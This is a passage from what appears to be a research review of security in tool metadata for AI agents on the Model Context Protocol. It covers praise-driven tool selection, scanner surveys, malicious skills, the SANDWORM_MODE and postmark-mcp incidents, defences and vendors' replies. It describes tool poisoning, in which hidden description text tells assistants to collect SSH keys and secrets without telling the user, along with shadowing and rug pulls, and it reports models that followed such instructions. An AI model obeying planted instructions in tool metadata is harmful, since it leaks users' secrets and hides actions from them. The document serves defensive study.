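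All four kinds together raised the praised tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. In application areas that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, did about as well as a single superlative.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's stated limit was too small for the request, such as three recipients for an email to 120, praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. Wang made this comparison between kinds of limits after seeing the data, and all the main results are provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. In an earlier and looser experiment,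 five models all favoured sales copy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 least strongly.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, took the persuasion out altogether. They offered five recent models sets of tools that could all do the task and that differed in only one field, apart from a random label to tell them apart. To separate the effect of that field from the effect of list order, they modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

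Pr(i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if the tool has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that version on the choice, and γ_i is the effect of the tool's position in the list. Among the statistically clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameter schemas and 1.48 for server names. In a choice between two tools, ignoring position, a β of 3.82 means that the agent chooses the tool with the favoured version e^3.82 / (e^3.82 + 1), or about 98%, of the time. A β of 1.48 gives about 81%.

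Seemingly trivial details produced these effects. When an email tool's recipient field was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the tool's share of calls in a two-tool choice fell to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. With `receiver`, the share was 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like a field for an account number rather than an email address. They also found 169 tools named `send_email` in a collection of MCP metadata, with 78 different sets of parameters. Developers' naming habits probably already influence whose tool an agent uses, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the choice.

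List order can matter as much as a tool's name or wording. When two listings were identical in Wang's main study, both models chose the first more often than the second, by 72 percentage points, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second in the earlier experiment. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 made correct calls to the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and to the second in 13.6%. Order effects this large could easily explain a model choosing a perfect copy every time.

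### Where promotion becomes manipulation

Shen and colleagues, in their catalogue of threats, list adding words such as "recommended" and "fastest" to a tool's description as a common example of a preference manipulation attack. Faghih and colleagues present much the same kind of edit as an opportunity for developers to promote their tools, but worry that attackers can exploit it. Neither view is clearly wrong, because the model receives the same word whether a developer calls a tool the fastest because it is, because they are proud of it, or because they want to steal the user's contacts.

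A rule against commands in tool descriptions would be the simplest to enforce. It would forbid telling the agent to use a tool before all others, but it would still allow boasts about the tool. It would also forbid legitimate instructions, such as a forecast tool's advice to use it for questions about the next seven days.

A rule against false claims would cover impersonation and invented user numbers, which seems right whatever the effect on selection. It wouldn't cover words like "world-class", because a registry couldn't check whether they are false. When Wang added made-up statistics and endorsements to vague praise in an exploratory test, the promoted tool's share fell by 2 points. If that result holds up, providers who stopped lying would lose very little of the advantage they get from praise.

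Forbidding all text whose purpose is to make agents choose a tool would go too far, because good documentation has the same effect. Li and colleagues found a clear rise in selection in 21 of 30 comparisons, and a clear fall in none, when descriptions explained parameters or return values. Usage examples, which MCP's guidance recommends, also helped in the 2025 tests. We want developers to include this information, and we can't reliably tell from the text whether they did so to help the model or to get their tool chosen.

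I think the distinction is real, but it depends less on the wording than on whether the claims are true, who runs the server and what the tool does with the data it gets. Squatting is the easiest case because a registry or host can verify identity, which is why Anbiaee and colleagues want each tool tied to a verified provider. Banning duplicate names would be a poor substitute, since many developers have innocently chosen `send_email`. Verifying a provider's identity can establish which company wrote "most trusted", but not whether the claim is true.

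Competition makes restraint difficult even for honest providers. Wang describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection, which was about 23 for GPT-5.4-nano. With two equally good tools, your share of the calls is then:

| | Rival's listing is plain | Rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Your listing is plain | 1/2 = 50% | 1/(κ + 1) ≈ 4% |
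| Your listing has praise | κ/(κ + 1) ≈ 96% | 1/2 = 50% |

Praise gains you about 46 points in either column, so it is worth adding whatever your rival does. If you both add it, you each return to 50% and have paid for the copywriting. The exact gain depends on κ, which was about 5 for a tool in the first position and 130 for one in the second, but the incentive remains for any κ above 1 as long as praise is cheap.

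Wang proposes a registry that would list capabilities and limits in structured fields, keep sales text away from the agent while it chooses, and shuffle the order, all without judging anyone's motives. On requests where a numeric limit mattered, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time with structured fields and no sales text, up from 49%. It reached 84% with plain prose that contained no praise, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. Labelling a tool "Sponsored" reduced how often it was chosen by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of five models in the exploratory tests, while a warning in the system prompt had a clear effect only on Claude.

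This seems to me more promising than a list of forbidden words, although nobody has tried it as a full registry design. Somebody would have to verify the fields, or providers would exaggerate there instead. The model would still need the schema to make a call, so parameter names would still influence it. Wang leaves it to legal scholars to decide whether existing advertising rules cover text that only a machine reads. In the meantime the work would fall largely to registries, and *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a review of where MCP defences sit, found the registry and supply-chain layer among the least defended.

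## Surveys of deployed servers and incidents with real victims

Researchers wrote the benchmark attacks and ran them on their own accounts and machines. Finding out whether anyone else hides instructions in structural metadata requires examining the servers that developers publish and attacks on real victims. Both kinds of evidence are easy to overstate. A scanner's alert can reflect text that merely matched a pattern, a developer's mistake or a planned attack, and a single headline figure can combine all three.

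### A 5.5% rate from four servers

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 1,899 open-source servers, 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning. The study used a general-purpose code analyser and a scanner made for MCP.

According to *AgentBound* (2025), a proposal for restricting what MCP servers can do, Hasan and colleagues ran the MCP scanner, Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, on only 73 servers. Four out of 73 is 5.48%, so the second figure almost certainly represents four poisoned servers. It would mean about 104 if it applied to all 1,899. If those 73 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

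A flag from MCP-Scan means the scanner found a definition suspicious. It doesn't establish who wrote the text, what they intended or whether any agent obeyed it. The scanner also misses hostile servers. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), it detected only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers, all four with poisoned descriptions. The 120 servers misbehaved in many different ways, so the result doesn't measure how often the scanner misses poisoned text, but it does suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe.

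### Eighteen suspicious descriptions

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in the summer of 2025 for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. A scanner they built searched tool descriptions for tags that mark a passage as important and for phrases that tell a model to disregard earlier instructions, using many combinations of synonyms. It flagged 18 servers.

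Li and Gao found the 18 by searching only the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere, not all 67,057 servers. The scanner extracted tools from about 31,000 entries in those registries, so the rate is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

Li and Gao then read the flagged descriptions. Most belonged to self-described proof-of-concept servers, including one made deliberately vulnerable for teaching. Five looked like honest mistakes. One of these five described a tool that listed the user's emails, and it included an instruction to call another tool afterwards to mark an email as handled. The developer apparently just wanted to explain a workflow, but if another connected server had a tool with the same name, the agent might call the wrong one. Li and Gao don't identify any of the 18 as an attack on real users.

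This is good evidence that crude tool poisoning was rare in public registries in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about subtler attacks. The word list could easily miss a calmly worded sentence about where emails must be sent. The search covered only descriptions, so it would have missed Kosman's parameter name. And because the scanner read source code, it couldn't detect what a remote server sends once it is running.

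### What hosts do with the metadata they receive

Li and Gao also connected their own poisoned servers to Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and ran each pairing of host and model five times. When a description contained instructions to misuse one of the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them in all 35 runs. GPT-4o followed them in 80% of runs in Cursor, 40% in Cline and 20% in Windsurf. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but still followed them.

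Averaged over all the tests, the same kind of instruction succeeded 88% of the time in a fake error message, which is content rather than metadata, and 75% of the time in a tool description. With five runs per setting, that gap is suggestive at best, and the tests used 2025 models.

The hosts did little to check the model's tool calls. When a user removed a server and then reopened an old conversation, the model could call a tool that appeared there, and all four hosts would try to run it even though it no longer existed. If two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran the one from whichever server came first in its configuration file, even when the model had called the other. An attacker's copy could therefore receive a call meant for the genuine tool. Cursor's makers acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue.

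Only Claude Desktop checked parameters at all. It sometimes blocked a shadowing attack and displayed a message about its usage policy, but at other times it displayed the message and ran the tool anyway.

### What registries let through

The same study found weaknesses in the registries that could let an attacker make a legitimate server malicious. The registry mcp.so lets developers publish example configurations, and some had included their own GitHub access tokens. Li and Gao found nine of these tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have rewritten the tool descriptions of a server that people already trusted.

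Another 516 entries, about 1% of those in the four registries, pointed to GitHub account names that their owners had deleted or given up. A stranger could register such a name, recreate the server under it and take over the listing. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-server". In about 80% of the groups, the packages were maintained by different developers.

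These numbers count opportunities for attack. Two developers can easily add different endings to the same word by coincidence, and the study doesn't show that anyone had taken over an abandoned account. Still, the registries would have done little to stop someone who tried.

### Larger scans in 2026

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, so their ratings are not much help in finding a few hostile ones. The team checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with one another.

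AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, got similar results from a small survey in April 2026. Two scanners produced 27 pattern matches across 433 tools on 33 servers, but 21 were false alarms. In those cases, the rules had flagged standard tool descriptions, which often contain legitimate instructions. The site described the other six matches as "genuine concerns", which are not necessarily attacks.

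Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, report 27,123 findings from 10,121 servers. Their alerts seem more reliable, since they reproduced 124 of the 150 they tested. But the researchers assume that every server is honest and look for flaws that an outsider could exploit. One server in their examples blocks dangerous commands but also offers a tool for writing files, so an attacker can write a forbidden command to a file and run the file. The total is therefore evidence of careless programming and doesn't include poisoned definitions.

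### Malicious skills

The surveys of agent skills have found many more confirmed attacks. A skill is a package of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes its two main parts, the front matter and the body. The front matter, the only part that is structural metadata, gives the skill's name and when to use it, much like a tool's name and description. The body contains the instructions, sometimes with commands or code.

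*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing the networking company Cisco, reports that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public registry of skills, making up about 20% of the total. These figures needn't conflict. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it analysed came from a few large campaigns, so the rate in any registry depends heavily on whether a campaign has targeted it.

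Confirmed malicious skills are much stronger evidence of attacks than flagged tool descriptions, but most of those attacks don't rely on hidden content in metadata. *MalSkillBench* classes most of its sample as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills hid a harmful payload behind a harmless cover story, and the payload in 34 of those was a malicious installer. One skill contained instructions for users to download a supposed driver. Another, presented as a tool for analysing shares, sent all its traffic through a server named in its text. In these cases the harm came from the skill's body or from outside software, and the totals don't separate out skills whose front matter alone misled an agent.

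### SANDWORM_MODE: poisoned descriptions in real malware

In February 2026 the security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) on the npm registry. Raj (2026) published an independent analysis, *SANDWORM_MODE*, for another company, Endor Labs.

The attackers named their packages with close misspellings of popular ones, including Claude Code's. A developer who installed one by mistake ran code that searched the machine for access tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency keys. If the worm found an npm token, it could add itself to the developer's own packages and publish new versions for other people to install.

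One module wrote an MCP server to the developer's disk and added it to the settings of any AI coding assistant it found, including Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code. According to SC Media, citing Socket, the server offered three tools whose mundane names suggested jobs like checking code. Raj found that every tool description ended with the same hidden request for the assistant to read SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, include them in the call, and not mention this to the user. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the technique with an addition tool ten months before it appeared in this working malware.

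This is the clearest known case of tool poisoning outside a laboratory, but it isn't evidence that the method succeeded in stealing secrets. The rogue server only saved the secrets to a file on the same machine, and Raj found no code that read the file back or sent it anywhere. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file later. Raj writes in the introduction that the worm tricks assistants into "exfiltrating" secrets, a stronger claim than the detailed analysis supports. Code analysis also can't show whether any assistant obeyed the description.

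It is also a little puzzling that the attackers used an assistant, since their code already had the developer's permissions and could open private files without a model's help. One advantage was that the entry in an assistant's settings stays there between sessions, so secrets created later could still end up in the file. A file read by a trusted assistant may also attract less attention than one read by an unknown program.

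The developers in this case mistyped the name of an ordinary package and installed malware that connected an MCP server they had not chosen. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within five minutes of their publication because of their disguised code and the publisher's other look-alike packages, not because of anything in the tool descriptions.

### postmark-mcp: malicious code under a borrowed name

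The security company Koi called postmark-mcp "the world's first sighting of a real world malicious MCP server". The npm package let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's official server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server.

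The malicious part of this case was code, though the case is easy to confuse with tool poisoning because it involved an MCP server. Koi says that nothing else changed in that version, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies it as malicious code. The model was given no malicious instructions to resist. It called an email tool correctly and received a report of success, while the copying happened where the model couldn't see it. Reading the tool's description carefully wouldn't have revealed the copying, and pinning the definition wouldn't have raised an alarm.

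Postmark-mcp was a rug pull carried out in code. It was also name squatting, though the borrowed name only had to fool the person choosing a package.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth led to active use. From this it estimates that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which it calls a guess. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads across all versions and dates the upload to 15 September 2025. OSV listed the package as malicious on 26 September. The figure of 300 looks high, because downloads don't correspond one-to-one with organisations and some people presumably installed a clean version and never updated. But anyone who sent email through version 1.0.16 also sent the publisher a copy, so real exposure is likely even though Koi names no victim.

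### Microsoft's warning and the GitHub demonstration

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft published a warning about poisoned tool descriptions in business software. It describes a finance team whose agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The server's maintainer changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server, which returns a plausible answer.

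This story is an illustration, so it shouldn't go on a list of victims. Microsoft says that attacks of this type were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it gives no number and declines to disclose details of any affected organisation. "Observed" could cover security tests as well as thefts. The statement has some weight because Microsoft's incident responders are in a good position to know, but nobody outside the company can check it. The post also recommends many Microsoft products.

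A demonstration that Invariant Labs published in May 2025 can also be mistaken for an attack through tool metadata. The researchers used GitHub's official MCP server and hid their instructions in the text of an issue in a public project. The agent read the issue with GitHub's genuine tools, then copied information from the user's private projects into a public pull request. This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, because the instructions were in the issue's content and the tool definitions contained no malicious instructions.

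### The documented cases

| Date | Case | Channel | Who controlled it | Demonstration or real victims | Structure or content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Invariant Labs' addition tool | Tool description | Owner of a connected server | Demonstration | Structure |
| Apr 2025 | WhatsApp, with a malicious server | Description changed after approval | Owner of a connected server | Demonstration | Structure |
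| Apr 2025 | WhatsApp, without a malicious server | Text of a message | Anyone able to message the user | Demonstration | Content |
| Apr–May 2025 | Trail of Bits and Embrace The Red | Tool description | Owner of a connected server | Demonstration | Structure |
| May 2025 | HiddenLayer and CyberArk | Parameter names and other schema fields | Owner of a connected server | Demonstration | Structure |
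| May 2025 | Invariant Labs' GitHub test | Text of an issue | Any GitHub user | Demonstration | Content |
| Aug 2025 | Google's Gemini assistants | Calendar titles and email subjects | Anyone with the user's address | Demonstration | Structure |
| Aug 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Page addresses, tab titles, hidden form fields | Owner of a website | Company's own test | Structure |
| Sep 2025 | postmark-mcp | Server code | Publisher of the package | Real users exposed, number unknown | Neither |
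| By Oct 2025 | GitHub Copilot Chat and Windsurf | Filenames | Whoever prepared the folder | Demonstration | Structure |
| By Nov 2025 | Docker's Ask Gordon | Repository descriptions and image labels | Publisher of the package | Demonstration | Structure |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini CLI repository | Text of an issue | Any GitHub user | Demonstration | Content |
| Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Cline | Probably an issue title | Any GitHub user | Demonstration, then a real compromise | Structure, if the title was the way in |
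| Feb 2026 | SANDWORM_MODE | Descriptions on a server that malware installed | Authors of the malware | Real malware, no confirmed theft by this route | Structure |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anyone able to open a pull request | Demonstration | Structure |
| 2026 | ClawHub skills | Mostly skill instructions and outside software | Publisher of the skill | Real attacks | Mostly neither |
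| Jun 2026 | Microsoft's finance agent | Description changed after approval | Maintainer of a connected server | Illustration, with a general claim of real use | Structure |

Twelve of the 17 rows are tests that researchers or companies ran. Four involve real attackers, and structural metadata is the known or likely channel in only two of those. The evidence linking the Cline case to an issue title is circumstantial. SANDWORM_MODE certainly included poisoned descriptions, but nobody has shown that they delivered a secret to the attackers. The public record therefore contains no fully documented case of a poisoned tool definition causing an agent to hand a real victim's data to an attacker.

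### How far the record can be trusted

Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed. An agent that follows a poisoned description makes calls it has permission to make, often to trusted tools. In Microsoft's scenario, every action is within the agent's normal limits, and the default settings may raise no alert. An investigator would need a copy of the tool definition from the time of the attack, and the attacker can change the definition back the next day.

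Surveys can also miss hostile servers that are online only briefly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) measured servers that were live on the internet, and 41.6% of those it had confirmed disappeared between runs about 72 hours apart. Most of them probably belonged to hobbyists who lost interest, but a hostile server could disappear just as quickly. Surveys of public registries can't cover the private servers that companies run internally.

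Even known cases may be missing from the usual records, as with Docker's Ask Gordon flaw. Hasan and colleagues want standard vulnerability databases to include weaknesses specific to MCP, which would make later counts more meaningful.

However, security companies have strong commercial reasons to find and publicise a real victim of tool poisoning, and they have been looking since April 2025. Koi announced its discovery of a single malicious line of code as a world first. If poisoned descriptions were stealing data on a large scale, someone would probably have published a convincing example by now.

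Attackers may have easier methods than poisoned metadata. The publisher of postmark-mcp needed one line of code, which worked every time and didn't depend on a model following instructions. Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub also used familiar tricks. Hidden text is more useful when attackers can't run code where the data is, for example when they control only a remote server or an issue title. Attackers have probably used poisoned metadata much less often than malicious code, but the surveys and incident reports aren't enough to estimate a rate.

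## Why metadata goes unchecked

Invariant Labs described tool poisoning in April 2025. More than a year later, Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven popular agent frameworks and found none that deliberately checked tool descriptions before passing them to a model. LangChain alone had about 126 million downloads a month, and some of the possible checks need few resources. Ignorance can't be the whole reason descriptions go unchecked. The other reasons are how earlier defences classify text, what descriptions are for, and disagreement about who should check them.

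### Definitions rank with the developer's instructions

Many defences against prompt injection start by ranking the sources of text. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) ranks the system message highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and tool outputs. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained a model to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. Tool definitions have no rank of their own. In the paper's main example, the planted instruction arrives in a web result, which has the lowest rank, but the system message describes the browser tool and how to call it, so the tool's definition shares the highest rank.

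OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, makes a similar division. Its 2025 versions gave tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. They did the same for quoted text in any message, including JSON, the format MCP servers use to send tool definitions. Read literally, that rule might cover a poisoned definition, but OpenAI's interface converts definitions into another syntax and puts them in the system message, where the model has little reason to read them as quotations.

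Two research defences from 2024, StruQ and SecAlign, split the input into only two parts, an instruction part for the application's request and a data part for the material to process. They train the model to ignore any instructions in the data part. A tool definition fits neither part. If it went in the data part, the model would learn to ignore legitimate advice on using the tool. Putting it in the instruction part would give a stranger's definition the same standing as the developer's request.

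CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, relies less on training. One model reads the user's request and writes a small program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security policies. An instruction in an email can't rewrite the program, because the first model never sees the email. But the first model needs the tool definitions to write the program, so this separation doesn't protect it from a poisoned definition. The policies could still prevent a theft, for example by refusing to send a private file to an unapproved address.

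Newer work has the same omission. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and mapped where an agent's content comes from. The map includes system instructions, user instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries and tool outputs, but not tool definitions. They note elsewhere that agents use schema descriptions to select tools. Their example of a tool that supplies hostile text is an email inbox, where the attack is in the message bodies.

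These schemes made sense while developers wrote their own tools. But putting a definition in a trusted position doesn't force a model to obey it. Claude Opus 4.8 often refused poisoned descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, so a model can learn to distrust a definition wherever the application puts it. Position helps to explain why the early defences overlooked definitions, but not why the software around the model still forwards them without checking them.

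### The early benchmarks used honest definitions

Researchers usually test a new defence on an existing benchmark. Two of the most influential for agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both date from 2024. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, with the attacks placed in tool responses. AgentDojo simulates office work, team chat, travel booking and banking, and plants instructions in the emails, messages and other data that an agent retrieves. When Shaikh and Montaruli sorted earlier work into 25 classes of attack, they listed AgentDojo only under tool result injection.

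The benchmarks' designers wrote all the tool definitions and made them harmless, so a defence can get a perfect score without protecting against malicious ones. CaMeL's results come from AgentDojo, so they couldn't have revealed the weakness described above.

Shaikh and Montaruli identify a second blind spot. Earlier benchmarks tested the agent as one unit, so they couldn't separate the model's resistance from any protection the framework added. A company choosing a framework so had no figures to compare, and a framework's maintainers would have gained little visible credit for adding a check.

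InjecAgent and AgentDojo reasonably focused on content such as web pages and emails, which carried most of the strangers' text that reached agents at the time. MCP didn't exist yet, although ChatGPT's plugins had let outside developers write tool descriptions since 2023. The gap in benchmark coverage has since largely closed. MCPTox appeared in August 2025, and by mid-2026 a framework's maintainers could choose among several benchmarks with poisoned tool definitions. What researchers measured in 2024 can explain why defences from 2024 and 2025 left metadata unchecked, but it is a poor excuse for the same omission in a framework released in July 2026.

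### A description is supposed to give instructions

The Model Context Protocol's page on tools, as revised on 28 July 2026, defines a tool's description as a "human-readable description of functionality", which sounds like documentation for people. The same page also advises server authors to put guidance for the model in that field, so descriptions will routinely contain instructions.

This makes a ban on instructions unworkable. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions. It raised nine false alarms, six of them on descriptions with sensible instructions to use a related tool instead. The mistake is understandable, because the most successful attacks in their experiment also referred to other tools.

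One proposal is for MCP to label each piece of text as prose or instruction, so that hosts can trust the two differently. This seems hard to apply to ordinary descriptions, because a sentence like "Use it for questions about weather in the next seven days" both describes a tool and tells the model when to use it. The server's owner would also choose the label, so a dishonest owner could pick whichever one hosts trust more.

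Fields with a fixed format can be checked without deciding what the text means. One of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios put an attack in a tool's name, which required characters that don't belong in a name, and ordinary format checks caught it. Amazon's Bedrock service, which they used to run the models, rejected the name in seven of the frameworks, and AG2 rejected it with its own check.

The July revision of MCP contains an even stricter check of this kind. A server can now request that the client copy a parameter's value into an HTTP header, so that network equipment can read it without opening the message. Clients that connect over HTTP must discard any tool whose header label is empty, is duplicated or contains control characters. The protocol's maintainers wrote this precise rule because a malformed header can confuse conventional software. They have no equivalent rule for a sentence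 that could confuse a model, and one would be much harder to write.

Still, some useful checks avoid this difficulty because they don't require judging what a description means. A program can detect that a description has changed without understanding either version. It could also flag any description that mentions a tool from a different server. That rule would have allowed the six harmless references to related tools, as long as those tools came from the same server. It would miss attacks that name no tool, and it wouldn't address squatting. The function of a description puts a perfect filter out of reach, but it doesn't explain why the frameworks have no check at all.

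### What the frameworks' code does

For each of the eleven frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli identified the place in the code where a server's description passes into the model's context.

No step in the process checks the metadata for instructions, claims of authority, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length. The frameworks also don't let developers limit the length of descriptions or restrict a server to an approved list, and none of them compares a new set of definitions with the previous one.

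Three features resemble defences, but each protects something else:

- Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call before it runs. The user sees the action but not the description that prompted it.
- Smolagents can run code in a sandbox. This limits the damage that the code can do, but the model reads the same description wherever the code runs.
- Pydantic AI checks that a schema has valid types and required fields. A description is valid as long as it is text.

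Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which happened to block 14 of the 45 attack scenarios. The experiment may have removed a similar accidental defence from some other frameworks. In five of them, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, a duplicate name would have caused an error or made the framework drop one of the two tools. The researchers' code merged the tool lists first and kept the malicious version. That was a fair way to test whether the text worked on the models, but it means the similar success rates across frameworks partly reflect how the researchers connected them. The merging doesn't affect what they found by reading the frameworks' code.

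Delay is unlikely to be the reason frameworks skip metadata checks. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, each framework requests a server's tool list at most once per session, and storing a fingerprint or searching for a few patterns would add negligible delay. They conclude that the maintainers have decided against such checks on principle, and the maintainers' replies mostly support this.

### The vendors' case

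Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, including the maintainers of the MCP SDK (the software development kit for building MCP clients and servers). All five were rejected:

| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Rug pulls | The host's review of tool calls is the protection |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on what the server supplied |
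| LangChain | Skipped validation of tool inputs | The function works as intended |
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | Changes to a schema | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| Haystack, from deepset | Tool poisoning | This is how a trusted configuration behaves |

(AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the related framework that Shaikh and Montaruli tested.)

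The SDK's maintainers relied on "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about notifications, because an attacker's server can change its tools without announcing it. Every call passes through the host before it goes out, and the host can refuse to send it.

LangChain's maintainers wrote that the library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This follows a sensible engineering principle that a library carrying data between two programs should deliver it unaltered, so that people can rely on it. The maintainers also can't know which servers a company trusts or which of its tools are sensitive, whereas the application's developer can.

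Microsoft and deepset argued that someone has to add a server to an application's configuration, and that this person should first check that it is trustworthy, as they would with any other outside service. On this view, a poisoned description results from a bad choice of server, not a flaw in the framework. Willison's point that a local server can read the user's files without a model's help strengthens this argument.

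In these replies, the vendors mostly agree that the checking belongs with the finished application and whoever runs it. Microsoft and deepset hold the person who connects the server responsible. Shaikh and Montaruli see less coherence and describe an "accountability vacuum" in which each layer passes responsibility to the next, with the SDK's maintainers delegating to frameworks and LangChain to the companies that make models. But the SDK's maintainers name the host in their reply, and the LangChain replies that Shaikh and Montaruli quote don't name anyone. All five reports concerned software for developers, so they can't show whether the makers of applications accept responsibility for checking.

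The second LangChain rejection is harder to defend. The rejected report was about a function that silently skipped schema validation for every MCP tool. A program can check types and required fields without interpreting prose, and a developer who supplies a schema would probably expect the library to enforce it.

### When a trusted server changes

A rug pull, in which a server changes after users have approved it, is the obvious problem for an argument based on trust. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that a trusted server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without fresh approval. Users are often unaware of these changes, whether harmful or not.

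A person may learn little from the host's review of each call, which the SDK's maintainers would cite as a remaining safeguard. In the WhatsApp demonstration, one of the NSA's examples, the main visible clue was a phone number. An automated review could do better, but only if the host has information about what the user meant to do.

The reply also applies to only one of the possible remedies. Pinning doesn't rely on announcements from the server, so an attacker can't defeat it by sending none.

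Microsoft rejected the AutoGen report, which was about changes to a schema, yet its own publications treat changes to tool descriptions as a security risk. Its June 2026 warning about a poisoned invoice tool describes a stage of the attack called "silent re-trust", in which altered instructions take effect without further review if the changed description doesn't trigger a new approval. *MCP03*, Microsoft's guide for Azure cloud customers, advises requiring a new approval after any change to a tool's description. These positions can be reconciled, because the warning and the guide address organisations that deploy agents, while the rejection concerned a bug report about a library. But if a library treats a server as trusted and never compares its definitions, those organisations have to build the approval trigger themselves.

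The July revision of MCP may make checking metadata slightly harder. According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions or an opening exchange of messages between client and server, so each request is now independent. This makes large services easier to run, but the opening exchange was also an obvious time to compare definitions, and client developers now have to choose another. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reported that the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

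Trust can also fail when the server's owner has done nothing wrong. Li and Gao found working GitHub tokens in a public registry, and a stranger could have used them to rewrite the definitions of someone else's server. After such a change, a user who had investigated the server carefully and rightly trusted its author would still have received the attacker's text. Vetting a server before connecting it doesn't protect users from later changes.

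The vendors' argument is strongest for local software, where an attacker can change the code without changing any descriptions, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. It is weakest for remote services, which can't reach the user's files without the agent.

Shaikh and Montaruli support their account of the threat with a survey of 7,973 remote servers, 40.55% of which had no authentication. Missing authentication is a real weakness, but authentication controls who may use a server, so the survey result is poor evidence of how often an agent connects to a server whose owner is hostile.

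### When a web page supplies the tools

In all the cases so far, someone at least chose to connect a server. WebMCP, a proposed addition to web browsers, removes that step by letting a web page offer tools to an AI agent. For example, a travel site could provide a flight search tool so that the agent doesn't have to click through forms. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, compares such pages to MCP servers whose tools run in the browser.

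Opening a page, perhaps by following a link, is enough to load its tools. Pages often load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and those scripts may be able to register tools too. Browsers have always had to treat any page as potentially hostile, and taking a visit as a decision to trust the site's tool definitions would reverse that.

The people designing WebMCP saw the problem early. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides by a Microsoft engineer, lists attacks through tool metadata first among its prompt injection risks, ahead of attacks through tool output. Minutes from W3C (2025), which hosts the design group, also separate the two kinds of attack that December. Binding rules came more slowly. The security section of the draft of 27 February 2026 was still empty apart from a link to a separate document, as Di Maio pointed out in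 a post to a W3C mailing list. Chrome 146 already contained an early preview of WebMCP, which users had to switch on.

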